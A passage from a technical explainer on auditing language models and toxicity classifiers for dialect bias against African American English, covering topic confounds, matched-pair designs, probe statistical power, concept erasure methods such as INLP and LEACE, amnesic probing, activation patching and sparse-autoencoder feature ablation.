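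To test the proxy explanation, the researchers fitted the regressions with and without topic. Including topic reduced the importance of the demographic features by 15.1% on average, with changes ranging from a 41.7% fall to an 11.8% rise across combinations of model, dataset and subject. If topic were standing in for group membership, including it should matter more on PRISM, where people had more choice of opening topic, than on the Community Alignment Dataset, where most people did not choose theirs. But the average fall was about 9% on PRISM and about 21% on the Community Alignment Dataset. The Community Alignment Dataset has much finer topic labels, which may account for some of the difference. ElasticNet may also shrink the demographic coefficients just because the model now includes hundreds of other strong predictors. The topic frequencies in PRISM are therefore better evidence for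 the proxy explanation than the 15.1% average fall.

The researchers also tried telling Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and to give fair advice to every group. On PRISM, the number of significant differences between groups fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and stayed at 18 for salaries.

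## Test designs that separate dialect from content

To show that a layer encodes dialect, an auditor needs a test that a probe can't pass just by detecting topic. Researchers use five main designs, and each leaves some confounds in place.

| Design | What the auditor does | Confound removed | Confound left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-balanced sample | Keeps equal numbers of AAE and SAE texts on each topic | One group writing about a topic more often | Differences within a topic, such as basketball and hockey under "sport" |
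| Separate topics or authors | Trains the probe on some topics or authors and tests it on others | Links between a dialect and one particular topic or person | Habits that go with a dialect on every topic, such as swearing |
| Within-topic probing | Trains and tests a new probe inside each topic | Everything that distinguishes one topic from another | Differences within the topic, and individual authors |
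| Topic-only baseline | Trains a classifier on topic labels alone and compares its score with the probe's | None, but it measures how much topic could explain | All of them |
| Matched pairs | Uses two versions of each text with the same meaning | Topic and sentiment | Side effects of the rewriting |

### Balancing and splitting by topic

Balancing shrinks the dataset. The invented collection of 2,000 weather tweets had only 200 SAE tweets about heat and 200 AAE tweets about snow, so a balanced sample can keep at most 200 tweets for each combination of dialect and topic, or 800 in all.

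Balancing also depends on the topic labels. These often come from software that groups texts by their wording, so it can separate them by dialect instead of topic. (Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model is a topic model.) If the software puts tweets with *finna* and *iont* into a separate group, the auditor has no SAE tweets in that group to balance them and discards the clearest examples of the dialect.

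A probe tested on new topics can still have learned topic from its training data, but this won't improve its test score. It may even score badly when the layer contains a good signal. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, demonstrated a similar problem with probes for the gender of a person mentioned in a sentence. They trained one probe on data where gender was unrelated to the kind of sentence, and another on data where gender was strongly correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. On balanced test data, the AUC was 0.699 for the first probe and 0.615 for the second. Each figure comes from a single random sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An auditor who tests on new topics should therefore balance the training data as well.

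Keeping authors or speakers from appearing in both the training and test sets makes it harder to divide the data evenly. When Mojarad and Tang did this, their test sets held 20% to 30% of the recordings instead of the planned 25%.

Within-topic probing can be adapted to confounds other than topic. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studies two gender signals in messages to the chat model Llama-3.2-3B: a writing style associated with women or men, and the name in the sign-off. Separate probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, and further probes tested conditioned versions of each task. If an auditor holds the name's gender fixed while probing for style, the probe can't rely on the name's gender to identify the style.

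A topic-only baseline, an example of what Garg calls a floor, needs the fewest resources of the five designs but is the hardest to interpret. A probe that beats it by only a few points may rely on topic plus a little dialect, or on dialect alone.

### Pairing by topic in a medical system

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) combined several of these designs to detect risk in questions patients type into a cancer centre's website. They worked with oncologists to define three scales, each scored from 0 to 2. Medical urgency covers physical symptoms, psychological urgency runs from no distress to suicidal intent, and topic sensitivity measures how emotionally heavy a subject is. Topic is a confound here too, because questions about liver metastases tend to be more urgent than questions about parking.

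For the two urgency scales, the method worked like this:

1. The team sorted 79,658 Czech search queries into clusters by topic.
2. A language model rewrote harmless queries as high-risk ones on the same topic, keeping the length and style similar.
3. A frozen model turned each query into a vector. The team subtracted the harmless query's vector from the high-risk one's and averaged the differences to get a direction w.
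4. The score of a new query is the dot product of its vector with w, after scaling w to length 1.
5. Each topic cluster went entirely into the training, validation or test data.

Pairing queries on the same topic cancels the topic out. In a simplified example, each vector has only a topic number and an urgency number. A harmless liver query is (5, 0) and its urgent version is (5, 2). A harmless parking query is (−3, 0) and its urgent version is (−3, 2). Subtracting the harmless version from the urgent one gives (0, 2) in both cases. If the team had subtracted the harmless parking query from the urgent liver query, the result would have been (8, 2), which mostly reflects topic.

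Some high-risk queries in the real data had no harmless partner. For these, the team subtracted the average of the harmless queries in the same cluster or, failing that, the average over all topics. The table shows the three probes' results. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Scale | High-risk training queries with a harmless partner | Variation in probe scores explained by topic | Agreement of probe with oncologists | Agreement between two oncologists |
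|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 12% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 22% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The topic sensitivity probe had no matched pairs, and for 82% of its high-grade queries the team had to subtract the average over all topics. The probe mainly learned to distinguish clinical questions from administrative ones. We would expect this without pairing, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment because topic sensitivity is a property of the subject matter, so even a good probe for it would depend heavily on topic.

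The team also checked whether the probes reacted to a query's wording rather than its content. Raising a query's medical urgency moved the probe's score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing the query at the same urgency. The ratio was 6.2 for psychological urgency and only 1.9 for topic sensitivity. A dialect auditor could run the same check by comparing the effect of rewriting a tweet in the other dialect with the effect of paraphrasing it in its original dialect.

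Pairing introduced a new confound on the two urgency scales. A language model wrote all the high-risk training queries, while patients wrote the harmless ones, so a probe could have learned to detect machine writing. The medical urgency probe agreed with the oncologists about equally well on real queries (0.65) and synthetic ones (0.63), which makes this less likely. But the team used the same 90 real queries to pick the best of 13 combinations of model and instruction and to report the results, so the agreement figures are probably somewhat too high.

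### Matched pairs

In sociolinguistics, the matched-guise technique asks listeners to judge speakers' personalities from recordings in two dialects or languages. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models. They call their method "matched guise probing", although it doesn't train a probe. It places a tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measures the probability that the model gives to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the score is

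q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [p(x | AAE tweet i) / p(x | SAE tweet i)]

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE version and 0.01 after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. If the two probabilities are equal, the pair contributes 0. The adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", even though the prompts never mentioned race.

An auditor can train an ordinary probe on the same pairs. Each topic occurs equally often with each dialect label, so topic gives no information about the label. The auditor should put both versions of a text in the same data split, as Hai and Li did with their pairs. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised the content of an AAE tweet in training will tend to label its SAE version AAE too, which will make the probe's measured accuracy too low.

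What else differs between the two versions depends on who or what wrote them.

**Human translations.** Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets that people had translated into SAE. Examples in the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), show that the translators changed more than dialect. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep" became "I am finally going to sleep", although *finna* means "about to". The translator also added a full stop and a comma and expanded "I'm". In another, the n-word became "guy". A probe could separate many such pairs by punctuation or the presence of a slur. The texts in each pair also differ in origin, since the SAE versions are all translations of spontaneous tweets.

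**Rule-based conversion.** Software such as VALUE replaces constructions in SAE sentences with their AAE equivalents. The auditor knows exactly which features the software added and how many. However, grammar rules alone don't reproduce the spelling and vocabulary of real AAE, or the way speakers combine its features. *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) uses a dataset containing only SAE to estimate how fairly a classifier treats AAE. Its estimates correlated only moderately with those from real AAE text.

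*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses handwritten pairs of texts, 15 of introductions and 20 of messages, with AAE features from a documented list. The study collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but its main test compares the average for each pair, so the sample size is 15 or 20. Asking a model about the same pair 50 times makes that pair's average more precise, but doesn't show that the result would hold for other texts.

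*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the matched-guise design to two Nigerian varieties. A language model translated 260 sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the translations. The paper acknowledges that the dialect features in these sentences reflect what the model has learned about the varieties. A probe trained on such text may detect a model's version of a dialect, which could be more uniform than the way people write it.

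How the auditor presents the pairs also affects the measured bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the two versions of a tweet separately and then together, and found more dialect bias when they were rated together. Moderation systems normally score one post at a time, so separate ratings are closer to how they work.

### Dialect or any departure from the standard?

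A probe trained on matched pairs may detect AAE specifically, or any departure from standard written English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) provides a hard test of which it detects by comparing dialect with random errors.

Yang first trained logistic regression probes on nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using reasoning problems written in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). The probes identified the dialect from the models' internal state at the point of answering with 99% to 100% accuracy. Topic can't explain this, since both versions pose the same problem. The way the models usually split unfamiliar spellings into fragments can't explain it either, since accuracy was still between 86% and just under 100% when Yang made the models read every text one character at a time.

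Yang then compared AAE with other changes to the SAE text, including translation into other languages and character noise such as swapped, dropped or inserted letters. At each layer, Yang measured the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and changed texts. Similarity followed much the same pattern for every kind of change. It was low at the input, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. An auditor therefore couldn't distinguish dialect from character noise from this pattern alone.

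Rewriting the problems in AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while noise and translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yet at the last layer, the representations of the AAE versions were closer to the originals than those of the other versions. The distance a change moves a representation is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

The size of this contrast depends partly on how much noise Yang added. Yang swapped or inserted characters at a rate of 5% or dropped them at a rate of 15%, and higher rates would presumably have done more damage. It is also hard to prove that two texts mean exactly the same thing. Yang checked this on other collections of pairs with a model that measures similarity of meaning. AAE and SAE versions of the human-translated tweets scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But SAE tweets with randomly swapped letters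 scored even higher, at 0.956, so the measure partly reflects spelling.

High probe accuracy on matched pairs shows that a layer encodes some difference between the African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) versions, but not which difference. The probe can then be applied to SAE texts with random errors and to texts in other dialects. If it labels most of them AAE, it detects departures from the standard rather than features specific to AAE. A stricter test is to train a probe to distinguish AAE from SAE texts with enough random errors to make them equally non-standard, so that the probe can't separate the two by detecting non-standard text alone.

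Hofmann and colleagues ran similar controls on their models' outputs. They measured how much more strongly a text evoked adjectives from a 1933 study of stereotypes about African Americans than it evoked other adjectives. The score was 0.097 for AAE tweets and 0.048 for SAE tweets with random errors, although the models predicted the noisy tweets less accurately. In a separate set of stories, the score was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect. These models respond to something more specific than non-standard English, but the noisy tweets still produced about half the effect. The researchers point out that random errors sometimes reproduce AAE features, such as a missing "is".

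### Should an auditor remove topic?

Auditors have the strongest reason to remove topic differences when they want to make a claim about dialect itself, because topic is then a confound. Matching texts on content can also make a real effect easier to see, because differences in content add random variation to the results.

A test that removes differences in content can miss some of the harm, because speakers of different dialects don't write translations of each other's posts. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of an employer that uses a language model to screen applicants' social media posts. Two applicants' posts will usually differ in content as well as dialect, and the model may react to both.

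Suppose that 40% of harmless AAE posts and 10% of harmless SAE posts are about encounters with the police. Suppose also that a toxicity classifier ignores dialect but wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts on this topic and 5% of all other harmless posts. Its false positive rate is 15% for AAE (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%) and 7.5% for SAE (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%). The classifier flags harmless AAE posts at twice the rate of harmless SAE posts, but a test on matched pairs would find no gap.

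Hofmann and colleagues used both approaches. Besides the translated pairs, they tested unrelated AAE and SAE tweets from Blodgett's corpus. They asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about the author of each tweet, with no other evidence. The preprint gives these rates:

| Decision | Matched pairs: AAE / SAE | Gap (points) | Unrelated tweets: AAE / SAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
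| Convict of a crime | 67.6% / 59.1% | 8.5 | 70.9% / 68.2% | 2.7 |
| Sentence to death for murder | 27.3% / 24.3% | 3.0 | 28.4% / 19.9% | 8.5 |
| Judge to have a low IQ | 65.2% / 60.5% | 4.7 | 70.7% / 59.9% | 10.8 |

AAE speakers fared worse in every comparison, so content can't be the whole explanation. But controlling for content made the gap larger for convictions and smaller for the other two decisions. Using paired texts rather than unrelated tweets also changed which adjectives the models associated with AAE. The adjective scores from the two settings correlated at 0.70 to 0.83 for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. We can't attribute these differences to topic alone, because the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. For example, only the pairs include translations.

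A claim that a layer encodes dialect should rest on a probe with topic controlled. A probe on ordinary, unmatched posts measures how well the layer separates the two groups by any means, including topic, which is relevant to how the system might treat them in practice.

### How much data a careful test needs

Controlling for topic usually leaves an auditor with fewer texts and a weaker signal, so a probe is more likely to miss it. Hai and Li worked out how likely this is under a simple model. In the model, a share *a* of the texts carries a marker of the group, which in their experiments was an explicit word such as "man" or "woman", and the rest are neutral. The separation *s* is the distance in the layer between the two groups' average marked texts, divided by the spread within each group. On average, neutral texts lie halfway between the two groups' marked texts.

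Under these assumptions, the highest AUC that any probe can reach is

AUC = a²Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The formula follows from drawing one random text from each group and asking how often the probe puts them in the right order.

- Both texts are marked with probability a². Their average scores differ by s, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the order is right with probability Φ(s/√2).
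- Exactly one is marked with probability 2a(1 − a). The average difference is then only s/2.
- Neither is marked with probability (1 − a)². The probe can only guess, and is right half of the time.

If 30% of texts are marked, the three cases have probabilities of 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49. With a very large separation of 8, the best AUC is

0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754

and with a separation of 1 it is

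0.09 × 0.760 + 0.42 × 0.638 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.581

The AUC can't rise much above 0.75 if 70% of the texts contain no marker, even if the markers are unmistakable. Hai and Li tested six language models on markers of gender, race, religion and age. The AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute when every sentence had a marker, but between 0.67 and 0.73 when 30% did.

If every text in a set of matched pairs contains a clear marker, any separation above 4 gives an AUC of more than 0.997, so a near-perfect score doesn't show how strong the signal is. Yang's probes were at least 99% accurate on pairs written to differ in dialect, but that may be a poor guide to how well a probe would do on ordinary tweets, many of which have few dialect features or none.

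A probe that detects nothing will rarely score exactly 0.5. On n test texts, half from each group, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), which is 0.033 for 300 texts. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. The true AUC then has to exceed 0.5 by 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard deviations (before rounding):

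AUC − 0.5 ≥ 2.49/√(3n)

For weak signals, Hai and Li turn this into a threshold for the marked share. With the same two risks, the smallest share that the auditor can expect to detect is about

a* ≈ 5.1/(s√n)

With a separation of 1 and 300 test texts, this is 0.29. The next table shows how many test texts an ideal probe needs, calculated with the full formula.

| Marked share | Separation | Best AUC | Test texts needed |
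|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.75 | about 30 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | about 310 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.59 | about 230 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | about 2,700 |

Real audits need more texts than the table lists, because the table leaves out the texts for training the probe and a trained probe is never quite ideal. In Hai and Li's simulations, the marked share had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold before trained probes detected the signal half the time. Cross-validation, which puts every text in the test set once, makes the results vary more and roughly doubles the required number of texts. A more complex probe is unlikely to help, because the formula's limit also applies to nonlinear probes. On real representations, MLPs typically scored slightly lower than linear probes.

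A null result is informative only if the test had enough data to detect the signal. Suppose a dialect probe has an AUC of 0.55 on 100 tweets. The standard deviation is 0.058, so the score is consistent with chance. But with so few tweets, even an ideal probe with a true AUC of 0.58 would have only about a 40% chance of passing the test, so the right conclusion is that there is too little data. With 1,000 tweets, the test would almost certainly detect a true AUC of 0.58, so a score close to 0.5 would let the auditor rule out a signal of that strength, though not a weaker one. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

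Comparing a probe with a topic-only baseline takes still more data, because the difference to detect is smaller. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compare pairs of probes using McNemar's test, which considers only the texts that exactly one of the two classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 400 tweets, the layer probe alone classifies 50 correctly and the topic baseline alone classifies 38 correctly. The probe's accuracy is three percentage points higher, but the test statistic is (50 − 38)²/(50 + 38) = 1.6, well below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. With 1,600 tweets and the same proportions, it would be 6.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the difference found in a small pilot study to estimate how much data the full study needs.

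### Does the theory fit dialect?

Hai and Li's theory divides texts into marked and neutral ones, with the neutral ones halfway between the groups. This division suits explicit words such as "man" and "woman" better than it suits dialect, because a tweet by an AAE speaker that contains no AAE features looks like SAE rather than something halfway between the dialects.

Hai and Li give a correction for neutral texts that are off-centre. If we place them at the centre of the SAE texts, the formula simplifies to

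AUC = aΦ(s/√2) + (1 − a)/2

With a marked share of 0.3 and a separation of 8, the best AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and the number of test texts needed rises from about 30 to about 90. An auditor who applied the original formula to dialect could therefore collect far too little data.

Texts also vary in how densely they use dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues used VALUE to create sentences of 10 to 15 words with either one AAE feature or at least three. The stereotype score was 0.029 with one feature and 0.069 with three or more. Scores also varied by feature. Habitual *be* scored 0.111 on its own, while dropping the *-s* from "she sings" scored 0.013. These scores measure outputs, but they suggest that a single value of s can't describe all AAE texts.

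The error from using an average separation can be modest. Suppose half of the AAE tweets have no AAE features, 30% have a separation of 1 from SAE and 20% have a separation of 3. The best AUC is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.760 + 0.2 × 0.983 = 0.675. If the auditor instead treats half of the tweets as marked and uses their average separation of 1.8, the formula gives 0.699. This is too high because Φ levels off, so the tweets above the average separation raise the AUC less than the tweets below it lower it. The auditor would plan for about 52 test texts but need about 68.

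The assumption that neutral texts carry no information is a bigger problem. Hai and Li applied a probe trained on sentences with gender words to sentences without them, such as those about a "person" in some profession. It distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. Similarly, tweets without any recognised AAE features can contain place names or topics that correlate with the dialect label. When Hai and Li made the labels of neutral sentences partly follow the stereotypes, the AUC no longer fell towards 0.5 as the share of sentences with gender words shrank, but levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69.

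Hai and Li leave a theory of graded markers to future work, but an auditor can already group the test tweets by their number of AAE features and report the AUC for each group against the same SAE tweets. If the probe detects those features, its AUC should rise with their number and be close to 0.5 for tweets that have none. A high AUC for tweets without features would suggest that the probe detects topic, or dialect features missing from the auditor's list.

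## Whether the classifier uses what it encodes

A well-designed probe can show that a layer encodes dialect. To find out whether the classifier uses that information, an auditor has to alter it in the layer and check whether the classifier's decisions change.

### Two classifiers that a probe can't tell apart

Suppose the last hidden layer of a toxicity classifier computes two numbers for each tweet. The hostility number c is positive for hostile tweets and negative for harmless ones. The dialect number d is 1 for AAE and −1 for SAE. Two classifiers share every layer up to this point and differ only in the decision layer, which flags a tweet if its score is above 0. Classifier A's score is c, and classifier B's is c + d.

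A dialect probe receives identical vectors from both classifiers, so it is 100% accurate on both. The auditor can tell the classifiers apart by setting d to 0 for every tweet.

| Tweet | c | d | A's score, before → after | B's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, AAE | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 |
| Harmless, SAE | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 → −0.5 | −1.5 → −0.5 |
| Hostile, AAE | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 |
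| Hostile, SAE | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 |

The edit changes nothing for A, which gives dialect no weight. B originally flags the harmless AAE tweet and misses the hostile SAE one, and the edit corrects both errors.

### Projecting out a direction

Real networks rarely keep dialect in a single number. A linear probe supplies a direction instead, namely its weight vector scaled to length 1, which we can call w. The auditor removes that direction from a representation h by computing

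h′ = h − (w·h)w

The product w·h measures how far h extends along w. Subtracting that multiple of w from h removes this component, so the probe computes the same score for every text. In the toy classifiers, w = (0, 1), so the formula just sets d to 0.

Now suppose hostile tweets were more common in AAE than in SAE in the probe's training data, and the probe learned w = (0.6, 0.8). For the hostile AAE tweet, h = (0.5, 1) and w·h = 1.1, so h′ = (0.5 − 0.66, 1 − 0.88) = (−0.16, 0.12). Classifier A's score drops from 0.5 to −0.16, and it stops flagging the tweet. The auditor would conclude that A uses dialect, but the score dropped because the edit removed hostility. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can pick up such a correlated feature even when the dialect signal alone would be enough to predict dialect.

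A confounded direction can also hide a real effect. If the probe had learned only a topic that doesn't affect the verdict, projecting out the probe's direction would leave d in place, and B would appear not to use dialect.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

After one projection, a new probe can often find dialect in another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which therefore repeats the projection with a new probe each time until no linear probe beats the majority baseline.

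Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which encode whether a word is associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear probe had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP still scored 85.0%. Nonlinear layers above the edit could recover the information in the same way. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to prevent this recovery by using a nonlinear probe to decide what to remove.

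The team also applied INLP to a classifier that predicted whether tweets were happy or sad. They built it on DeepMoji, trained it on AAE and SAE tweets, erased dialect from its hidden layer and retrained the decision layer. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rate between the dialects.

| Share of happy tweets in AAE | Accuracy, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
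|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 |

In the 80% version, dialect helps predict the label, so a classifier that relied on it should lose accuracy when INLP removes it. But 67% is well below the 75% that remained on balanced data. INLP may have removed some information about sentiment, or the classifier may have learned less about sentiment because dialect was an easier clue. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the risk of removing sentiment by training each probe only on tweets with the same sentiment label. Because they retrained the decision layer, the narrower gap is better evidence that erasure can repair a classifier than of how much the original relied on dialect.

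INLP can remove a large part of the representation. One experiment trained 300 probes in succession for a classifier that predicted people's occupations from BERT's representations of their biographies. The average gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 18.4 points to 9.5, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the representation less.

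*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual training losses, exactly when the groups have the same average representation. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations. For two groups, the formula reduces to

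h′ = h − [gᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / gᵀΣ⁻¹g] g

where μ is the overall average, g is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in h vary together. The fraction measures how far a text lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of g. The guarantee covers only linear probes and holds exactly only on the data used to compute the averages.

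### When the label goes with the dialect

The difference between the dialects' averages contains whatever differs between the two sets of texts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when that difference includes the main-task label. For example, in the toy classifier, let c be 1 for hostile tweets and −1 for harmless ones, and suppose that 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets are hostile. With equally many tweets in each dialect, the averages of (c, d) are (0.6, 1) for AAE and (−0.6, −1) for SAE. LEACE then turns (c, d) into (c − 0.6d, 0).

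| Tweet | Share of its dialect | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, AAE | 80% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Harmless, AAE | 20% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Hostile, SAE | 20% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Harmless, SAE | 80% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Classifier A did not use dialect before the edit, but it now scores hostile tweets 0.4 if they are in AAE and 1.6 if they are in SAE. If A flagged tweets that scored above 0.5, it would stop flagging the hostile AAE ones, and an auditor would wrongly infer that it had been using dialect. The edit also changes A's average scores from 0.6 for AAE and −0.6 for SAE to 0 for both. LEACE makes the two averages equal for any linear decision layer, so the disappearance of a gap between them is no evidence that dialect caused the gap.

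He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an edit gave both dialects the same average among hostile tweets and the same average among harmless ones. A larger share of the AAE tweets are hostile, so the overall AAE average would still lie closer to the hostile average. Making the overall averages equal too would require removing the linear difference between hostile and harmless tweets.

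Their alternative equalises the averages only within each label. In the example, it leaves c alone and replaces d with 0.6c, so the second number carries no information about dialect beyond what hostility already provides. Classifier A's scores stay the same, and B's become 1.6c whichever dialect the tweet is in, as a test of use requires. He and colleagues tested the method on images, including chest X-rays in which a chest tube often accompanied a collapsed lung. After standard LEACE, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method kept this leakage at a similar level and recovered most of the accuracy that a linear diagnosis classifier had lost under LEACE. The proof also applies to vectors from text, but the method accounts only for the main-task label, so topic can still contaminate the direction unless the auditor balances it too.

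### Amnesic probing

A network may also perform worse after erasure just because the edit damaged its representations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, control for this by removing the same number of random directions. Their test has three steps:

1. Erase a property from a layer with INLP and measure how the network's output changes.
2. Remove equally many random directions from the original representations and measure the change again.
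3. Count the property as used only if erasing it does more damage than removing the random directions.

They applied the test to BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy was about 94% before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property erased |
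|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

BERT encodes where phrases start, but erasing this information didn't reduce its accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy didn't correlate significantly with the damage from erasure. That damage also needs to be compared with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. For grammatical relations, the erasure method, INLP, removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 at random did almost as much damage.

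A finding that a network doesn't use a property applies only to the task and layer tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Removing random directions controls for the amount of damage but not for confounding. If a dialect probe has partly learned profanity, erasing its directions will change toxicity verdicts much more than removing random ones, and the classifier will seem to use dialect even if it relies only on profanity. A second control partly addresses this problem. Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true value of the erased property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical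 relations, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information. Full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was removed, because the retrained layer may compensate for unrelated losses.

An auditor who adapts amnesic probing to a toxicity classifier should compare each dialect's false positive rate before and after removing the dialect information, because overall accuracy can stay the same while false positives shift from one dialect to the other.

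### Swapping activations between matched pairs

Erasure can produce representations unlike those of any real text. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by copying values from another text. With a matched pair, it works like this:

1. Run the AAE version through the classifier and record its toxicity score.
2. Run the SAE version, record its score, and save the activations of one component, such as an attention head.
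3. Run the AAE version again, but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two original scores has disappeared.

Detoxify gave "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76 and "I can't forget you" 0.03. If patching one component lowered the first score to 0.20, it would close 77% of the gap (0.56 of 0.73). The auditor would repeat this for many pairs and also copy activations in the other direction to see whether harmless SAE texts start to score as toxic.

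Patching a complete layer reveals nothing, because everything above it then receives exactly what the SAE version would have supplied, and the whole gap closes. The auditor has to patch something smaller. Single words are awkward, since the two versions often split into different numbers of word pieces. One option is to patch only the vector that the decision layer reads. Another is to swap only the part along a probe's direction:

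h′ = h(AAE) + [w·h(SAE) − w·h(AAE)]w

Patching a whole component needs no probe, but it copies every difference between the two texts. In one of Hofmann and colleagues' pairs, the translator had replaced the n-word with "guy", so a patch that closed the gap for that pair might have removed the slur rather than the dialect. Swapping only along the probe's direction w copies less, but the result then depends on whether that direction is confounded. As a control, the auditor can patch between two AAE paraphrases of the same text. Robbani also used a form of patching, replacing attention-head outputs with those for another demographic group.

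### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer unit to edit than a layer or an attention head. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few active features chosen from many thousands:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ, fᵢ measures how active the feature is in a given text, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are 0 for any one text, which often lets researchers describe what a feature responds to. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its fᵢ to 0 and runs the rest of the network.

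In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used this method on Gemma-2-9B, Google's text-generating model. They asked whether they could reduce stereotypes about race, gender and education without damaging the model's ability to recognise which group a name suggests. They gave the model lists of eight names or occupations and had it write a label, such as "Asian" or "Female", after each one.

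They selected the top 100 features per layer in two ways. Correlated features were those whose activity best tracked a demographic label, much as a probe's weights do. Output-driving features were those with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the label the model wrote. They estimated this effect by gradually increasing a feature from zero to its actual value and averaging its influence along the way.

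The bias score in the table measures how far the labels for each occupation depart from a reference, and zero means no departure. For race and gender, the reference is an equal share for every group. For education, it is official US statistics. Shan and Mueller used the name task to select the race and gender features and the occupation task to select the education features.

| Attribute | Features ablated | Accuracy on names | Bias score for occupations |
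|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | Output-driving | 92.9% | 0.599 (−34%) |
| Race | Correlated | 95.2% | 1.125 (+24%) |
| Gender | None | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender | Output-driving | 88.0% | 0.644 (−6%) |
| Gender | Correlated | 87.5% | 0.656 (−4%) |
| Education | None | – | 1.692 |
| Education | Output-driving | – | 2.969 (+75%) |
| Education | Correlated | – | 1.172 (−31%) |

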